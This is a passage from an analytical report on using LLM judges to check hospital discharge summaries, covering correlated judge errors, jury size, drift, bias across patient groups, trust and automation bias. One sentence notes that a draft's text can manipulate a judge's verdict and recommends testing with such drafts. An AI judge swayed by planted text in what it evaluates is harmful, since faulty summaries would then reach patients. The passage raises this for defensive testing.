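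All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between resemblance and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had answered 51% correctly on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B had answered 41%.

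Goel and colleagues did not establish that similarity to the judge causes the higher marks, because they could not make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its ability. Both studies used models that are now old, but newer models may not be better. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

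### Preference for a model's own family

A judge can favour output from its own model family because the judge and the model it evaluates make the same mistakes, or because it gives higher scores to a familiar style. Most models in the German study gave their own answers high ratings. Either cause could explain this, or the ratings could be accurate.

Li and colleagues suggest showing a judge the same content under different models' names. This would reveal whether the name affects the score, but a judge that never sees a name can still make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft. A better test for the hospital would use drafting systems from two model families and a judge from each, with physicians' verdicts as the reference standard. If each judge missed more of the faults in its own family's drafts, the relationship between the models would be the likely cause. With only one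 drafting system, a high miss rate might just mean that the system's faults were hard to spot.

### How much a jury adds

The MedJUDGE framework recommends using a judge from a different model family than the system it evaluates, and a jury from several families where the clinical risk is higher. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a jury of nine models from seven families. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither, a task similar to checking a draft's statements against a record. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label was the reference standard.

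On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the jury's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets, the best judge beat the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli estimated that on the main set, the majority vote of nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time.

A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss as a number of effective votes:

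effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. When r is 0.391, nine judges provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Some of the "wrong" verdicts may be defensible, because people disagreed about many pairs. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided the equivalent of only 2.67 independent votes. Using only the best judge from each family lowered the equivalent number of independent votes on the main set to 1.93. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors all came from different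 companies.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of paired chatbot answers. The correlation between their errors was 0.56 on 400 general pairs and 0.60 on 300 pairs about safety. The correlations for three of Google's Gemini models were lower on the same pairs, at 0.42 and 0.32. In this comparison, using judges from three companies instead of one did not make their errors more independent.

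Effective votes measure how independent the judges' errors are, and adding weak judges to a jury can raise their number. Adding five small open models to the six leading ones raised the number of effective votes on the general pairs from 1.88 to 3.83. But the jury of eleven was right on 91.5% of those pairs, while a jury of just GPT, Claude and Grok was right on 93.3%. On the safety pairs, the larger jury did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

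The high correlation between accurate judges' errors may partly reflect mistakes in the reference labels, because good judges will all disagree with a wrong label. Suppose 4% of labels are wrong and three judges each match the labels 92% of the time. Even if the judges' real errors were independent, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of labels barely changed the correlation for their main jury. But the judges in that jury were weaker, and their own errors far outnumbered the apparent errors that a few wrong labels would add.

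The hospital's most direct check is to count the faulty drafts that two judges both miss. If each judge catches 80 of 100 faulty drafts and their errors are independent, both will miss about four. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both will miss about 14, and the second judge will catch only about six of the 20 that the first one missed.

### MedJUDGE's error model

None of the studies in the MedJUDGE review measured how errors combine when a system uses several judges. Li and colleagues therefore offer a simple model in which each judge errs on 15% of cases and the errors of judges from the same family have a correlation of 0.6. Some of their printed results do not match their formulas, so the figures below are recalculated.

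Their example is three judges in sequence, which check a discharge summary for accuracy, medication safety and clarity. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them errs is:

1 − (1 − p)³ = 1 − 0.85³ = 38.6%

For correlated errors, the model uses an approximation:

1 − (1 − p)³ × [1 + 3r × p / (1 − p)] = 19.1%

Li and colleagues write that correlation increases the error of the sequence, but their formula roughly halves it. The error should decrease, because more cases have no errors when errors fall on the same cases, but the formula gets the size of the decrease wrong. If the correlation r were 1, the three judges would make identical errors and the result should be 15%, but the formula gives 6.1%.

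The second arrangement is a majority vote. With independent errors, the probability that at least two of the three judges are wrong is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 5.7% + 0.3% = 6.1%

The paper prints 0.057, which is the first term alone and leaves out the cases where all three judges err. For correlated errors, the formula moves the result part of the way back to a single judge's error rate:

6.1% + 0.6 × (15% − 6.1%) = 11.4%

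This is the same as assuming that the three judges act as a single judge in 60% of cases and independently in the other 40%. That assumption gives a more sensible figure for the sequence, 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 38.6% = 24.4%.

| Three judges, each wrong in 15% of cases | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one errs, MedJUDGE's approximation | 38.6% | 19.1% |
| At least one errs, judges act as one in 60% of cases | 38.6% | 24.4% |
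| The majority errs | 6.1% | 11.4% |
| All three err, judges act as one in 60% of cases | 0.3% | 9.1% |

When the judges' errors are correlated, the majority vote lowers the error rate from 15% to 11.4%, a 24% reduction at three times the cost. This is 40% of the reduction that independent judges would achieve, but the paper gives 24% for this share as well.

The last row matters most if the hospital has three judges look for the same faults and sends a draft to a physician when any of them flags it. A fault then gets through only if all three judges miss it. If each judge misses 15% of faults, a correlation of 0.6 makes this about 27 times as likely as independent errors would.

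The model supports the general conclusion that a jury helps less as its members' errors overlap more, but it can't predict the error rate of a real system. The 15% comes from agreement statistics in the reviewed studies, which are not error rates. The 0.6 comes from Kim and colleagues' finding that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. That figure is not a correlation, because it doesn't show how often both models are wrong on the same case. For judges that can only pass or flag, it would always be 100%, since two wrong verdicts on the same draft must be identical.

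Hossain and colleagues measured correlations close to 0.6, but between judges from different companies and on material that isn't clinical. The exact value matters because the framework sets a provisional error limit of 10% for uses such as checking clinical documents. If each judge has a 15% error rate, a jury of three meets that limit only if the correlation is below about 0.44. A jury with Kohli's average correlation of 0.39 would meet it, but one with the 0.56 for GPT, Claude and Grok would not. Li and colleagues call their figures preliminary and tell hospitals to measure error rates and correlations on cases that experts have labelled.

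### Choosing judges for each case

A fixed jury uses the same judges for every draft, even if some of them do badly on long drafts or certain topics. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible system, Jury-on-Demand, developed at the bank Wells Fargo. It starts with ten judges and a set of outputs that people have scored. For each judge and criterion, a statistical model learns to predict from the text's length, complexity and topic whether the judge's score will be close to the human score. For each new case, the system selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, giving more weight to those predicted to be more reliable.

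Kendall's tau measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same outputs. On whether answers stayed true to their source documents, Jury-on-Demand, which chooses judges case by case, reached a tau of 0.68 with human scores. This was only 0.03 higher than the best fixed jury, which reached 0.65 with weights fitted to human scores. The best single judge reached 0.63, and a plain average of all ten judges reached 0.58.

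Gemini 2.0 Flash often gave top scores to long answers with unsupported content, and the system, as intended, chose it least often for long answers. But selection can't help when all ten judges lack the same knowledge. Li and colleagues at Wells Fargo found that the jury did worse on long, complex answers, and that predicted reliability tended to be lower when the jury failed. A hospital could therefore send a draft to a physician whenever no judge is predicted to be reliable.

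The hospital would need physicians' scores for its own drafts, because what the system learned in one field carried over only partly to others. It would also have to count the faulty drafts that the jury passed, since Kendall's tau doesn't give that number.

### When the model or the guidelines change

The hospital's judge may run on a model that another company can update without notice. After an update, the agreement figure in the brochure would describe a model no longer in use. An update can also make the judge worse while the hospital's monthly figures seem to improve. Suppose the judge's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60%, so that it flags 775 of 10,000 drafts instead of 875. If staff correct the flag rate with the old sensitivity, they will conclude that the fault rate has dropped from 5% to 3.7% when it has not changed.

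In the MedJUDGE framework, Li and colleagues recommend fixing the model version and regularly running the judge on sentinel cases, which are drafts with known verdicts. They suggest an alert if performance moves more than 5% from its starting level. The mix of cases determines whether this works. If only 5% of the sentinel drafts are faulty, as in daily practice, a judge that stopped catching faults altogether would lose just four percentage points of agreement, too little to trigger the alert. The hospital should include many more faulty drafts and track sensitivity separately.

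A judge can also become outdated without changing. Suppose new guidelines shorten a course of blood thinners from twelve months to six. A judge that relies on the old rule will still pass drafts that give the old duration. It will also score perfectly on the sentinel cases, because their verdicts follow the old rule too. Physicians would then have to update those verdicts and add drafts that the judge should now flag. Giving the judge the current guideline with each draft would help, if someone keeps the guideline up to date.

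### Patient information that the judge never sees

The MedJUDGE review found no tests of how judges use a patient's history, and it doesn't measure how many errors result from this gap. The hospital's judge receives the patient's record, but the record may be incomplete. For example, the order to stop the blood thinner might be in a nursing system that isn't connected to the judge. If the physicians who label the calibration set see only the same incomplete record, they will pass the draft too, and the judge's verdict will count as correct. The hospital can detect such errors by having physicians label a sample of drafts using all the information it has about each patient.

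The judge may also receive a fact and fail to use it. To test this, the hospital can pair one draft with two versions of the record that differ in a single detail. For example, if the draft recommends penicillin, the judge should flag it when the record mentions a penicillin allergy and pass it when the record does not.

The text that a judge reads can also manipulate its verdict, so the hospital's tests should include drafts written to do this.

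### Differences between groups of patients

Li and colleagues argue that judges may be biased against some groups of patients because the judges' training data come mostly from Western, English-language academic hospitals. Their review found almost no tests of this, so the size of any such bias in clinical judging is largely unknown.

Agreement figures could easily hide such a difference. Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients need an interpreter, and 5% of drafts are faulty in both groups. The judge catches 370 of the 450 faulty drafts for other patients but only 30 of the 50 for patients who need an interpreter, so it misses 18% of faulty drafts in the larger group and 40% in the smaller. It passes 95% of sound drafts in each group. Its overall sensitivity is still 80%, and its agreement with physicians is nearly the same for both groups, at 94.4% for the larger and 93.3% for the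 smaller.

Li and colleagues recommend giving the judge equivalent cases that differ only in details such as race or gender. The verdict should stay the same unless a physician confirms that the detail is medically relevant, as sex can be when a medicine is dangerous in pregnancy. This test detects direct responses to those details but would miss problems caused by the content of the records, such as a history that is vague because the patient spoke through an interpreter. To find those, the hospital has to measure sensitivity separately for each group. Even with 50 faulty drafts from patients who needed an interpreter, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%.

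### Filters and rankers that act as judges

A patient's record can be too long for a drafting system to read in full, so another program may rank the notes by relevance and supply only the top ones. The ranking program determines which facts can appear in the summary, so it is one of the "hidden judges" that Li and colleagues describe. None of the studies they reviewed audited such components. They also apply the term to programs that route questions to different models and, less plausibly, to multiple-choice benchmarks, which don't determine what happens to a particular patient's draft.

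Suppose 125 of the hospital's 500 faulty drafts omit something because the ranker left out the relevant note. If the judge receives the same selection of notes, it can't catch those omissions, but it may still catch 300 (80%) of the other 375 faulty drafts. Physicians who check drafts against the same selection would then report a sensitivity of 80%, but the sensitivity against the full record would be 60% (300 of 500).

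The hospital can find such components by tracing one patient's record from storage to the finished summary and listing every step that scores, removes, ranks or redirects material. It then needs a log of what each step leaves out. A physician can read a random sample of the discarded notes and count how many contain something the family doctor needed to know.

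## Trust, reliance and what each party needs to know

A hospital that traces every hidden judge and measures sensitivity for each patient group knows a good deal about its automated judge. The patient who takes a summary home knows none of this, and the physician who signs it on the ward sees only the word "pass", yet both rely on the judge. Whether they have good reason to trust it depends partly on what trust is, which philosophers and engineers define differently.

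### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

We can rely on people because of their habits, their fears or their interest in profit. The philosopher Annette Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that we trust them when we depend on their goodwill and give them a chance to harm us that we don't expect them to take. Her example of the difference is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but not betrayed their trust.

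Baier defines trust as reliance on another's goodwill. An automated judge has no goodwill, so by this definition a patient can rely on it but not trust it. The patient can still trust the physician who signed the summary and the managers who bought the judge, and these people could betray that trust.

Engineers use the word more broadly. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Reliance is behaviour, and it depends on factors such as workload as well as on trust. A ward physician with three minutes per draft may sign whatever the judge passes without trusting the judge, so the hospital can't infer trust from the number of drafts that physicians sign unread.

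Lee and See describe what happens when people's trust in automation doesn't match its capability. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add that trust in an AI system is always trust that it will do something in particular, which they call a contract. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract, whether or not anyone trusts it. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the system worse would reduce the trust. Trust based on a system's professional-looking screens is unwarranted,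 even if the system is excellent, because the screens would look the same if its predictions got worse.

More trust is therefore not always better. In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example of people who placed their savings with the fraudster Bernard Madoff. She argues that people should aim to give and refuse trust intelligently, by judging whether others are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

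### Would trust fall if the judge got worse?

Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether trust is warranted. Researchers measure people's trust in a system, change how well the system actually works, and measure trust again. If the trust is warranted, it should rise or fall with the system's performance.

The hospital probably wouldn't notice if the judge's sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%. The share of passed drafts that are faulty would rise from 1.1% to 2.2%, which a physician who skims them is unlikely to detect. The monthly check of 59 passed drafts is not much better at revealing the change. It finds at least one fault in about 48% of months when sensitivity is 80%, and in about 73% of months when it is 60%.

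The hospital would learn much more from a set of 100 faulty sentinel drafts. The judge should flag about 80 of them at its old sensitivity and about 60 at the new one. If the hospital treated 70 or fewer flags as a sign that sensitivity had dropped, it would be wrong less than 2% of the time, whether or not there had been a drop. Someone would still have to tell the ward. Otherwise physicians will keep signing as before, and their trust will not depend on how well the judge performs.

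Physicians might try to assess the judge by the reasons it gives. Jacovi and colleagues call this kind of trust intrinsic. It requires people to understand how the system actually reached its decision and to find that reasoning acceptable. A judge's written justification is poor evidence of either, since Shergadwala found that judges could repeat a verdict almost every time while giving different reasons. Extrinsic trust instead rests on how the system behaves in tests and in use. Jacovi and colleagues describe it as trust in the evaluation scheme, so the test labels have to be right, the test cases have to resemble future ones, and the score has to measure what the contract promises.

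### Why patients have to trust the people who check

A patient is in a weaker position than the physician, and the following argument says what the patient's trust can rest on:

1. Trust in a judged summary is warranted only by evidence that bears on the patient's own case.
2. Most patients cannot assess that evidence.
3. Their trust therefore has to rest on the people who check the judge, and on the remedy if the check fails.

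Durán and Jongsma argue that a reliable process is enough, which conflicts with the first premise. If a process is rarely wrong, a patient can reasonably accept its results without seeing any evidence, much as people accept a thermometer reading without knowing how the manufacturer tested the thermometer.

This view is right that the patient doesn't have to hold the evidence. But somebody has to look for evidence that fits the patient, because a judge can do well on average but badly for some groups, such as patients who need an interpreter. For those patients, the figure that matters is the one for their group. Nobody can find such evidence for a single person's summary, so "the patient's own case" has to mean the narrowest relevant group with enough cases to measure.

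The second premise underestimates patients in one respect, because a patient may remember that the ward stopped a medicine and notice that the summary doesn't mention it. It also leaves out professionals, who may be no better than patients at assessing an AI system. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists, who had some mathematical understanding of the models, developed unwarranted trust. If ward physicians can't assess the judge either, more people depend on whoever checks it.

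Patients aren't trained to assess the checkers, so the conclusion may seem only to shift the problem from trusting the judge to trusting the checker. Jacovi and colleagues accept that laypeople can gain trust in an AI system through an expert's opinion, but they treat choosing the expert as a matter of trust between people. People have more practice deciding whether to trust each other than whether to trust an AI system. A patient can ask whether the company that sells the judge also pays the person who checks it, and can see whether a complaint gets an answer. But patients learn little about the checker's competence this way, so they can still trust the wrong one.

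Remedies also have limits. *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on responses from computer science and law, recommends investing in recourse for errors in proportion to the risk. If a family doctor renews a blood thinner that the ward stopped because of a bleed, a phone line that gets the medicine list corrected the next day might prevent a second bleed, which compensation couldn't undo.

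Baier observes that people may have to keep buying food from a shop after someone has poisoned some of it, and concludes, "We can still rely where we no longer trust." Many patients likewise have no practical choice of hospital, so a hospital can't cite full wards as evidence that patients trust its automated judge.

### Two hospitals with the same judge

Suppose two hospitals use equally accurate automated judges, and each sends out 100 faulty summaries a year that its judge passed. Hospital A tells patients and family doctors that an automated judge checked the summary, and gives them a phone number to call if something looks wrong. Because of their calls, it corrects 40 of the 100 summaries before anyone acts on them. Hospital B doesn't disclose the judge and corrects none of its 100.

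Patients depend on everything the hospital does, so the hospital that leaves 60 errors uncorrected deserves more trust than the one that leaves 100. The two would deserve equal trust if only the judge's reliability mattered. Someone who thinks a reliable process is enough can still agree that the first hospital deserves more trust, by counting the corrections as part of the process.

The disagreement returns if Hospital B secretly corrects 40 errors too. Both hospitals are then equally safe, but if they stopped correcting errors, A's patients might notice that nobody answered the phone, while B's patients would have no way to find out. Trust in A is better warranted because it is more likely to fall if the hospital's performance falls.

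But disclosure does not make up for a worse judge. If B's judge caught 90% of faulty drafts instead of 80%, it would pass only 50 faulty summaries. Even if B corrected none of them, its patients would be safer than A's, although they would have less reason to believe they were safer.

A survey might find that patients trust Hospital B more than Hospital A because only A's patients hear about errors, but that would be no reason to copy B. Purves, Sturm and Madock object in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* that lists of criteria such as fairness, accountability and transparency don't explain why meeting them makes an AI system or an organisation trustworthy. The hospital example suggests part of an explanation for transparency, which is that it helps when it lets people detect errors and get them corrected. A notice that nobody can act on doesn't let them do either.

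### The decision each party faces

Different parties need different facts because they use the judge's verdicts for different decisions.

| Party | Decision or question | Most useful fact | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward physician | May I skip rereading this summary? | Share of passed drafts that are faulty, by type of fault | 1.1% overall |
| Patient | Who checked this, and whom do I ask? | Name of the physician responsible and a contact who can correct errors | A name and a phone number on the summary |
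| Buyer | Does it hold on our records? | Sensitivity and specificity on local records, with sample sizes | 80% and 95%, if the hospital measured them itself |
| Regulator | Which groups fare worse? | Sensitivity for each patient group, with the number of faulty drafts | 30 of 50 for patients who need an interpreter, 370 of 450 for others |
| Court | What is the known error rate? | Error rate for the disputed kind of verdict, for the version then in use | 1.1% of passes and 54% of flags are wrong |

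### The ward physician

Ferrario and Loi (2022) connect trust in medical AI with the need to monitor it during use. The ward physician must decide whether to check each draft that the automated judge has passed. The best available evidence of what clinicians want to know comes from a related kind of tool.

*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, organised with healthcare professionals, regulators and data scientists. The group examined three models that predicted heart attacks from the records of 10,000 invented people.

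The clinicians cared more about overall performance and regulatory approval than about how the models worked, though they did want to know which patient characteristics a model relied on. The data scientists showed them bar charts of how each characteristic had affected a single prediction. The data scientists had thought the charts were simple, but the clinicians said they would take too long to interpret on a busy ward.

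The group saw each model's sensitivity, specificity and precision (the share of patients labelled high-risk who really were), along with a summary measure of accuracy. None of these directly measures how often a reassuring result is wrong. The neural network had a sensitivity of 75%, a specificity of 85% and a precision of 43%, which together imply that roughly 4% of the people it labelled low-risk had in fact had a heart attack. A clinician deciding whether to look further would need that figure, just as the ward physician needs the fault rate among passed drafts.

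The physician also has to weigh how long rereading takes. If a full check takes ten minutes and finds every fault, the 875 flagged drafts take about 146 hours and yield 400 faults, or one every 22 minutes. The 9,125 passed drafts would take about 1,520 hours and yield 100, or one every 15 hours, which few hospitals would pay for. But if the judge's misses were mostly stopped medicines, the physician could check only the medicine list in each passed draft, which might take a minute. Lee and See call it functional specificity when people trust a system for some of its functions and not others.

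Clinicians may not choose tools on such grounds. In *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools* by Guhan, Hurley and colleagues (2025), about 20 developers discussed tools that use sensor data, such as facial movements, to help assess mental health and neurological conditions. One said physicians often ask for very high performance but are more likely to adopt a tool that fits their work and saves time, and also consider whether respected colleagues use it. If this developer's impression is accurate, part of clinicians' trust is unwarranted, because colleagues may keep using a tool after its performance has dropped.

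### The patient

The developers whom Guhan and colleagues interviewed thought patients need understandable information that doesn't cause unnecessary anxiety. One said that anything a company shows patients about their disease should be clearly actionable. These suggestions are sensible, but they come from people who build the tools, 15 of whom worked in industry. The MHRA workshops didn't include patients either. The case for giving patients a name and a phone number therefore rests on the argument about trust and remedies, and a hospital should ask its own patients whether they want this.

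A sentence about sensitivity would help few patients, because they can't change how thoroughly the judge checks their summary. But they can compare the medicine list with what they remember from the ward. If the summary names the responsible physician and includes an invitation to call about differences, patients can provide a check that doesn't depend on the judge or the record. However, someone who was unconscious for most of the stay has little to compare, and a phone line in one language excludes many of the patients whose summaries the judge may check least well.

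European law gives patients less than this. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, analysed how the EU AI Act applies to a tool that helps intensive care units decide which patients can move to another ward. They found that the Act mainly regulates the relationship between providers, who develop systems, and deployers, and says little about the needs of clinicians who use them. Deployers of high-risk systems must tell people when such a system is involved in a decision that affects them. That would answer part of the patient's first question but would not tell them whom to call. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). Whether a judge of discharge summaries would count as high-risk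 depends on its intended use.

### The buyer

A hospital choosing a judge will receive scores based on other people's records. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, argue that managers learn little about their own organisations from such scores. Given an "11% hallucination rate", for example, a manager can't tell 11% of what, for whom or under which conditions. They want evidence on practical questions, such as whether a tool saves staff time or creates rework, and whether it shifts liability to frontline workers.

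At the invented hospital, rework takes physicians about 79 hours for every 10,000 summaries, which they spend checking 475 sound drafts that the judge flagged by mistake. A second hospital with longer records and abbreviations new to the judge might have twice as many false flags, and it would not learn this from the company's brochure.

Schwartz and Waters propose to collect better evidence through FRAME, a forum that plans large trials in which remote participants use commercial AI systems on realistic tasks. Their paper introduces the forum and partly argues for it, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than that FRAME would solve it. For high-stakes uses, the trials would rely on substitute tasks that don't put anyone at risk. The trials might show how people respond to a "pass" from an automated judge, but a hospital would still have to test the judge on its own records.

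A local test can refute a company's advertised sensitivity without being very precise. If the company claims 90% and the judge catches 80 of 100 faulty local drafts, the 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 87%, so the claim is unlikely to hold at this hospital. The main difficulty is finding 100 faulty drafts for the test.

Customer ratings are no substitute. In *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), O'Neill writes that consumer rankings help people place trust only if they come from a representative sample of people responding to a standardised product. Hospitals that agree to appear in a company's brochure are not a representative sample, and the judge is not a standardised product if each hospital uses its own rubric, threshold and model version.

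### The regulator

The regulators in the MHRA workshops wanted to know which characteristics drove each model's predictions, and whether these made clinical sense. All three models relied heavily on a history of angina or heart attack, but living in the North East of England was among the five most influential factors in only one, where it roughly doubled the odds of a heart attack. The regulators concluded that developers should compare several models before choosing one, and look at more than performance.

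When a model uses a short list of weighted characteristics, a regulator can see that a patient's region affects the prediction and ask whether this reflects a real difference in health or an accident of the data. An LLM judge has no such list, so the regulator can't do this to the same extent and has to examine results instead, by asking for the judge's sensitivity in each patient group.

Even then, the regulator has to decide what counts as equal treatment. Jacovi and colleagues note that there are several formal measures of fairness and that no system can satisfy all of them. Suppose the judge has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity in two groups, but 5% of drafts are faulty in one and 20% in the other. Then 1.1% of passed drafts are faulty in the first group and 5% in the second. If the regulator asks only about the judge's error rates, it will miss that patients in the second group face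 more than four times the risk. The drafting system would cause this difference, but physicians who skim passed drafts would leave more of its faults in place for the second group.

### The court

A court usually looks back at one summary and one injury, so the relevant error rate depends on whether the automated judge passed or flagged that summary. If the hospital defends a physician who signed a passed draft without rereading it, that rate is the 1.1% of passes that are wrong. If a patient's lawyer argues that the physician should have acted on a flag, it is the 54% of flags that are wrong. Either side could mislead the court by citing the automated judge's 94% agreement with physicians, which measures neither error rate.

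The hospital must also have known the figure, or been able to know it, on the day of the verdict. A later test of a newer model is little evidence of what the hospital could have known then. Hummel and colleagues report that the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs, which could show what the automated judge received and which version was running. Neither the MHRA workshops nor the interviews by Guhan and colleagues included court judges, so they offer no direct evidence of what courts would find useful. The rules for admitting such figures as evidence and whether to blame the physician who signed are separate matters.

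### When a person sees the automated verdict

In each of these decisions, someone may give the automated verdict too much weight, which researchers call automation bias. In the hospital, this would mean that physicians overlook faults they would have noticed if the output had not been marked "pass".

In a pilot study that followed their workshops, Alattal and colleagues examined how AI advice affects clinicians. Eight practising clinicians each read ten artificial patient records, half of which described patients at high risk of a heart attack. For each patient, they first made their own diagnosis and listed the factors behind it. They then saw the neural network's diagnosis, its confidence and an explanation.

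Before seeing the AI's answers, at least half of the clinicians identified each of the five high-risk patients as high-risk, but a majority correctly classified only one of the five low-risk patients. The AI correctly classified four of the five patients in each group, and the clinicians had correctly classified the two patients it got wrong.

Following the clinicians' collective verdict would therefore have given six correct diagnoses, and always following the AI would have given eight. Someone who knew which to believe in each case could have got all ten right. Over-reliance on the AI would have given more correct diagnoses than following the clinicians, but it would have missed a patient at high risk of a heart attack. The team chose the ten cases to include two AI errors, so these are not typical error rates. The regulators also pointed out that some "low-risk" patients might have had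 a heart attack after the data ended.

Alattal and colleagues report that explanations of individual predictions increased clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy overall, but that over-reliance on the AI's suggestions raised legal concerns about safety. The study can't show whether seeing the AI's answer first would have made over-reliance worse, because all eight clinicians diagnosed the patient before seeing that answer. They also saw the AI's diagnosis, confidence and explanation together, so the study can't separate their effects.

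In a review of research on appropriate trust in AI, Jonker, Tielman and colleagues list confidence scores and explanations among the remedies researchers have tried. The workshops give reason for caution about both. The group saw two of the neural network's predictions, one right and one wrong, each with 97% confidence. The explanation for the wrong one cited the patient's age, history of stroke and other factors that made clinical sense. A clinician who relied on either the score or the explanation would probably have accepted both predictions.

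### When over-reliance outweighs the judge's help

Over-reliance doesn't necessarily make a judge harmful. Suppose ward physicians notice 50% of faults when they read drafts without a verdict, 20% when the judge has marked the draft "pass", and all of them when the judge has flagged it. Without the judge, 250 of the hospital's 500 faulty drafts would go out. With it, physicians catch the 400 that the judge flags and 20 of the 100 that it passes, so 80 go out.

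In general, the judge helps if

sensitivity > (c₀ − c₁) / (1 − c₀ + (c₀ − c₁))

where c₀ is the share of faults that physicians notice without a verdict and c₁ the share they notice after a pass. With 50% and 20%, the limit is 0.30 / 0.80 = 37.5%.

The hospital's judge is far above this limit on average, but it may be below it for particular faults. Suppose the judge catches only 10% of dangerous combinations of medicines because it has the same gaps in knowledge as the drafting system. Physicians would find 10% through flags and a fifth of the remaining 90% by themselves, or 28% in total. Without the judge, they would find 50%. With the judge, physicians would miss fewer faulty summaries overall, but they would miss more of those with dangerous combinations of medicines.

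The most obvious protection is to have physicians read each draft before they see the verdict, as the clinicians did in the pilot study, but the hospital would then lose most of the time it hoped to save. It could instead hide the verdict for a random sample of drafts, or always require a separate check for the kinds of fault the judge handles badly.

The hospital can also measure how much a "pass" affects its own physicians. It would insert faults into copies of sound drafts, show half of the altered copies with a "pass" and half without a verdict, and count how many faults physicians notice in each group. If the true rates of noticing faults were 40% in one group and 60% in the other, about 97 drafts per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because some physicians are more careful than others, each should see drafts from both groups.

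Jacovi and colleagues warn that an experiment doesn't measure trust unless people depend on the system and something is at stake. Physicians who know that a draft is only a test may read it more carefully or less carefully than usual. The hospital would get more realistic results by mixing altered drafts into ordinary work, provided that the physicians consent beforehand and someone removes every inserted fault before a summary leaves the ward.

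## How reliability is stated to people who did not build the system

The hospital can test its judge because it has the drafts, the records and the physicians. A family doctor, or a second hospital considering buying the same judge, usually has only a published figure. How far they can trust that figure depends on what was counted, who counted it, which standard they used, how many cases they included and whose data they used. Companies have made strong claims without answering several of these questions.

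### One severe error in 100,000 summaries

Dallas-based Pieces Technologies sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. In a press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that the software had written more than 1 million summaries, with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%. A hallucination is false or misleading content that an AI model generates. The company guaranteed its low rate by contract, and its chief executive said the company was on track for fewer than one severe error per million summaries.

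Later advertising put the severe rate below 1 in 100,000 and the "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, which is the same number. This is a hundred times lower than the 2023 figure, which the release's subtitle gave as "<.001" with no percent sign, meaning less than 0.1%. Few readers would notice that adding a percent sign to those digits makes the claim a hundred times stronger. They also could not tell from the two figures whether the software had improved or the company had changed how it counted.

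In September 2024, Texas announced a settlement with the company. *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. The state did not give its own estimate of the error rate.

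Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figure. In a reply included in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company objected that the agreement doesn't mention the safety of its products and said the industry had no common way to classify hallucinations in hospital summaries by risk. If so, each seller decides what counts as "severe", and a buyer can't interpret the rate without that definition.

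The settlement carried no financial penalty. If Pieces advertised a metric, it had to disclose how it defined and calculated the metric, or have an outside auditor check its performance. A hospital that reads the definition knows what the company counted but still has to trust the count. An auditor can verify the count, but if the hospital hears only that the audit went well, it may not learn that "severe" excludes the errors it fears most. Pieces also had to tell customers about known risks and misuses that could cause harm. The agreement runs for five years, though the company can ask to end it after one.

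The company's method relied on an automated judge. A spokesperson told the trade publication Healthcare Dive that the company selected summaries at random and had an "adversarial AI" compare them with medical records. The AI flagged any summary that might contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviewed and corrected the flagged ones.

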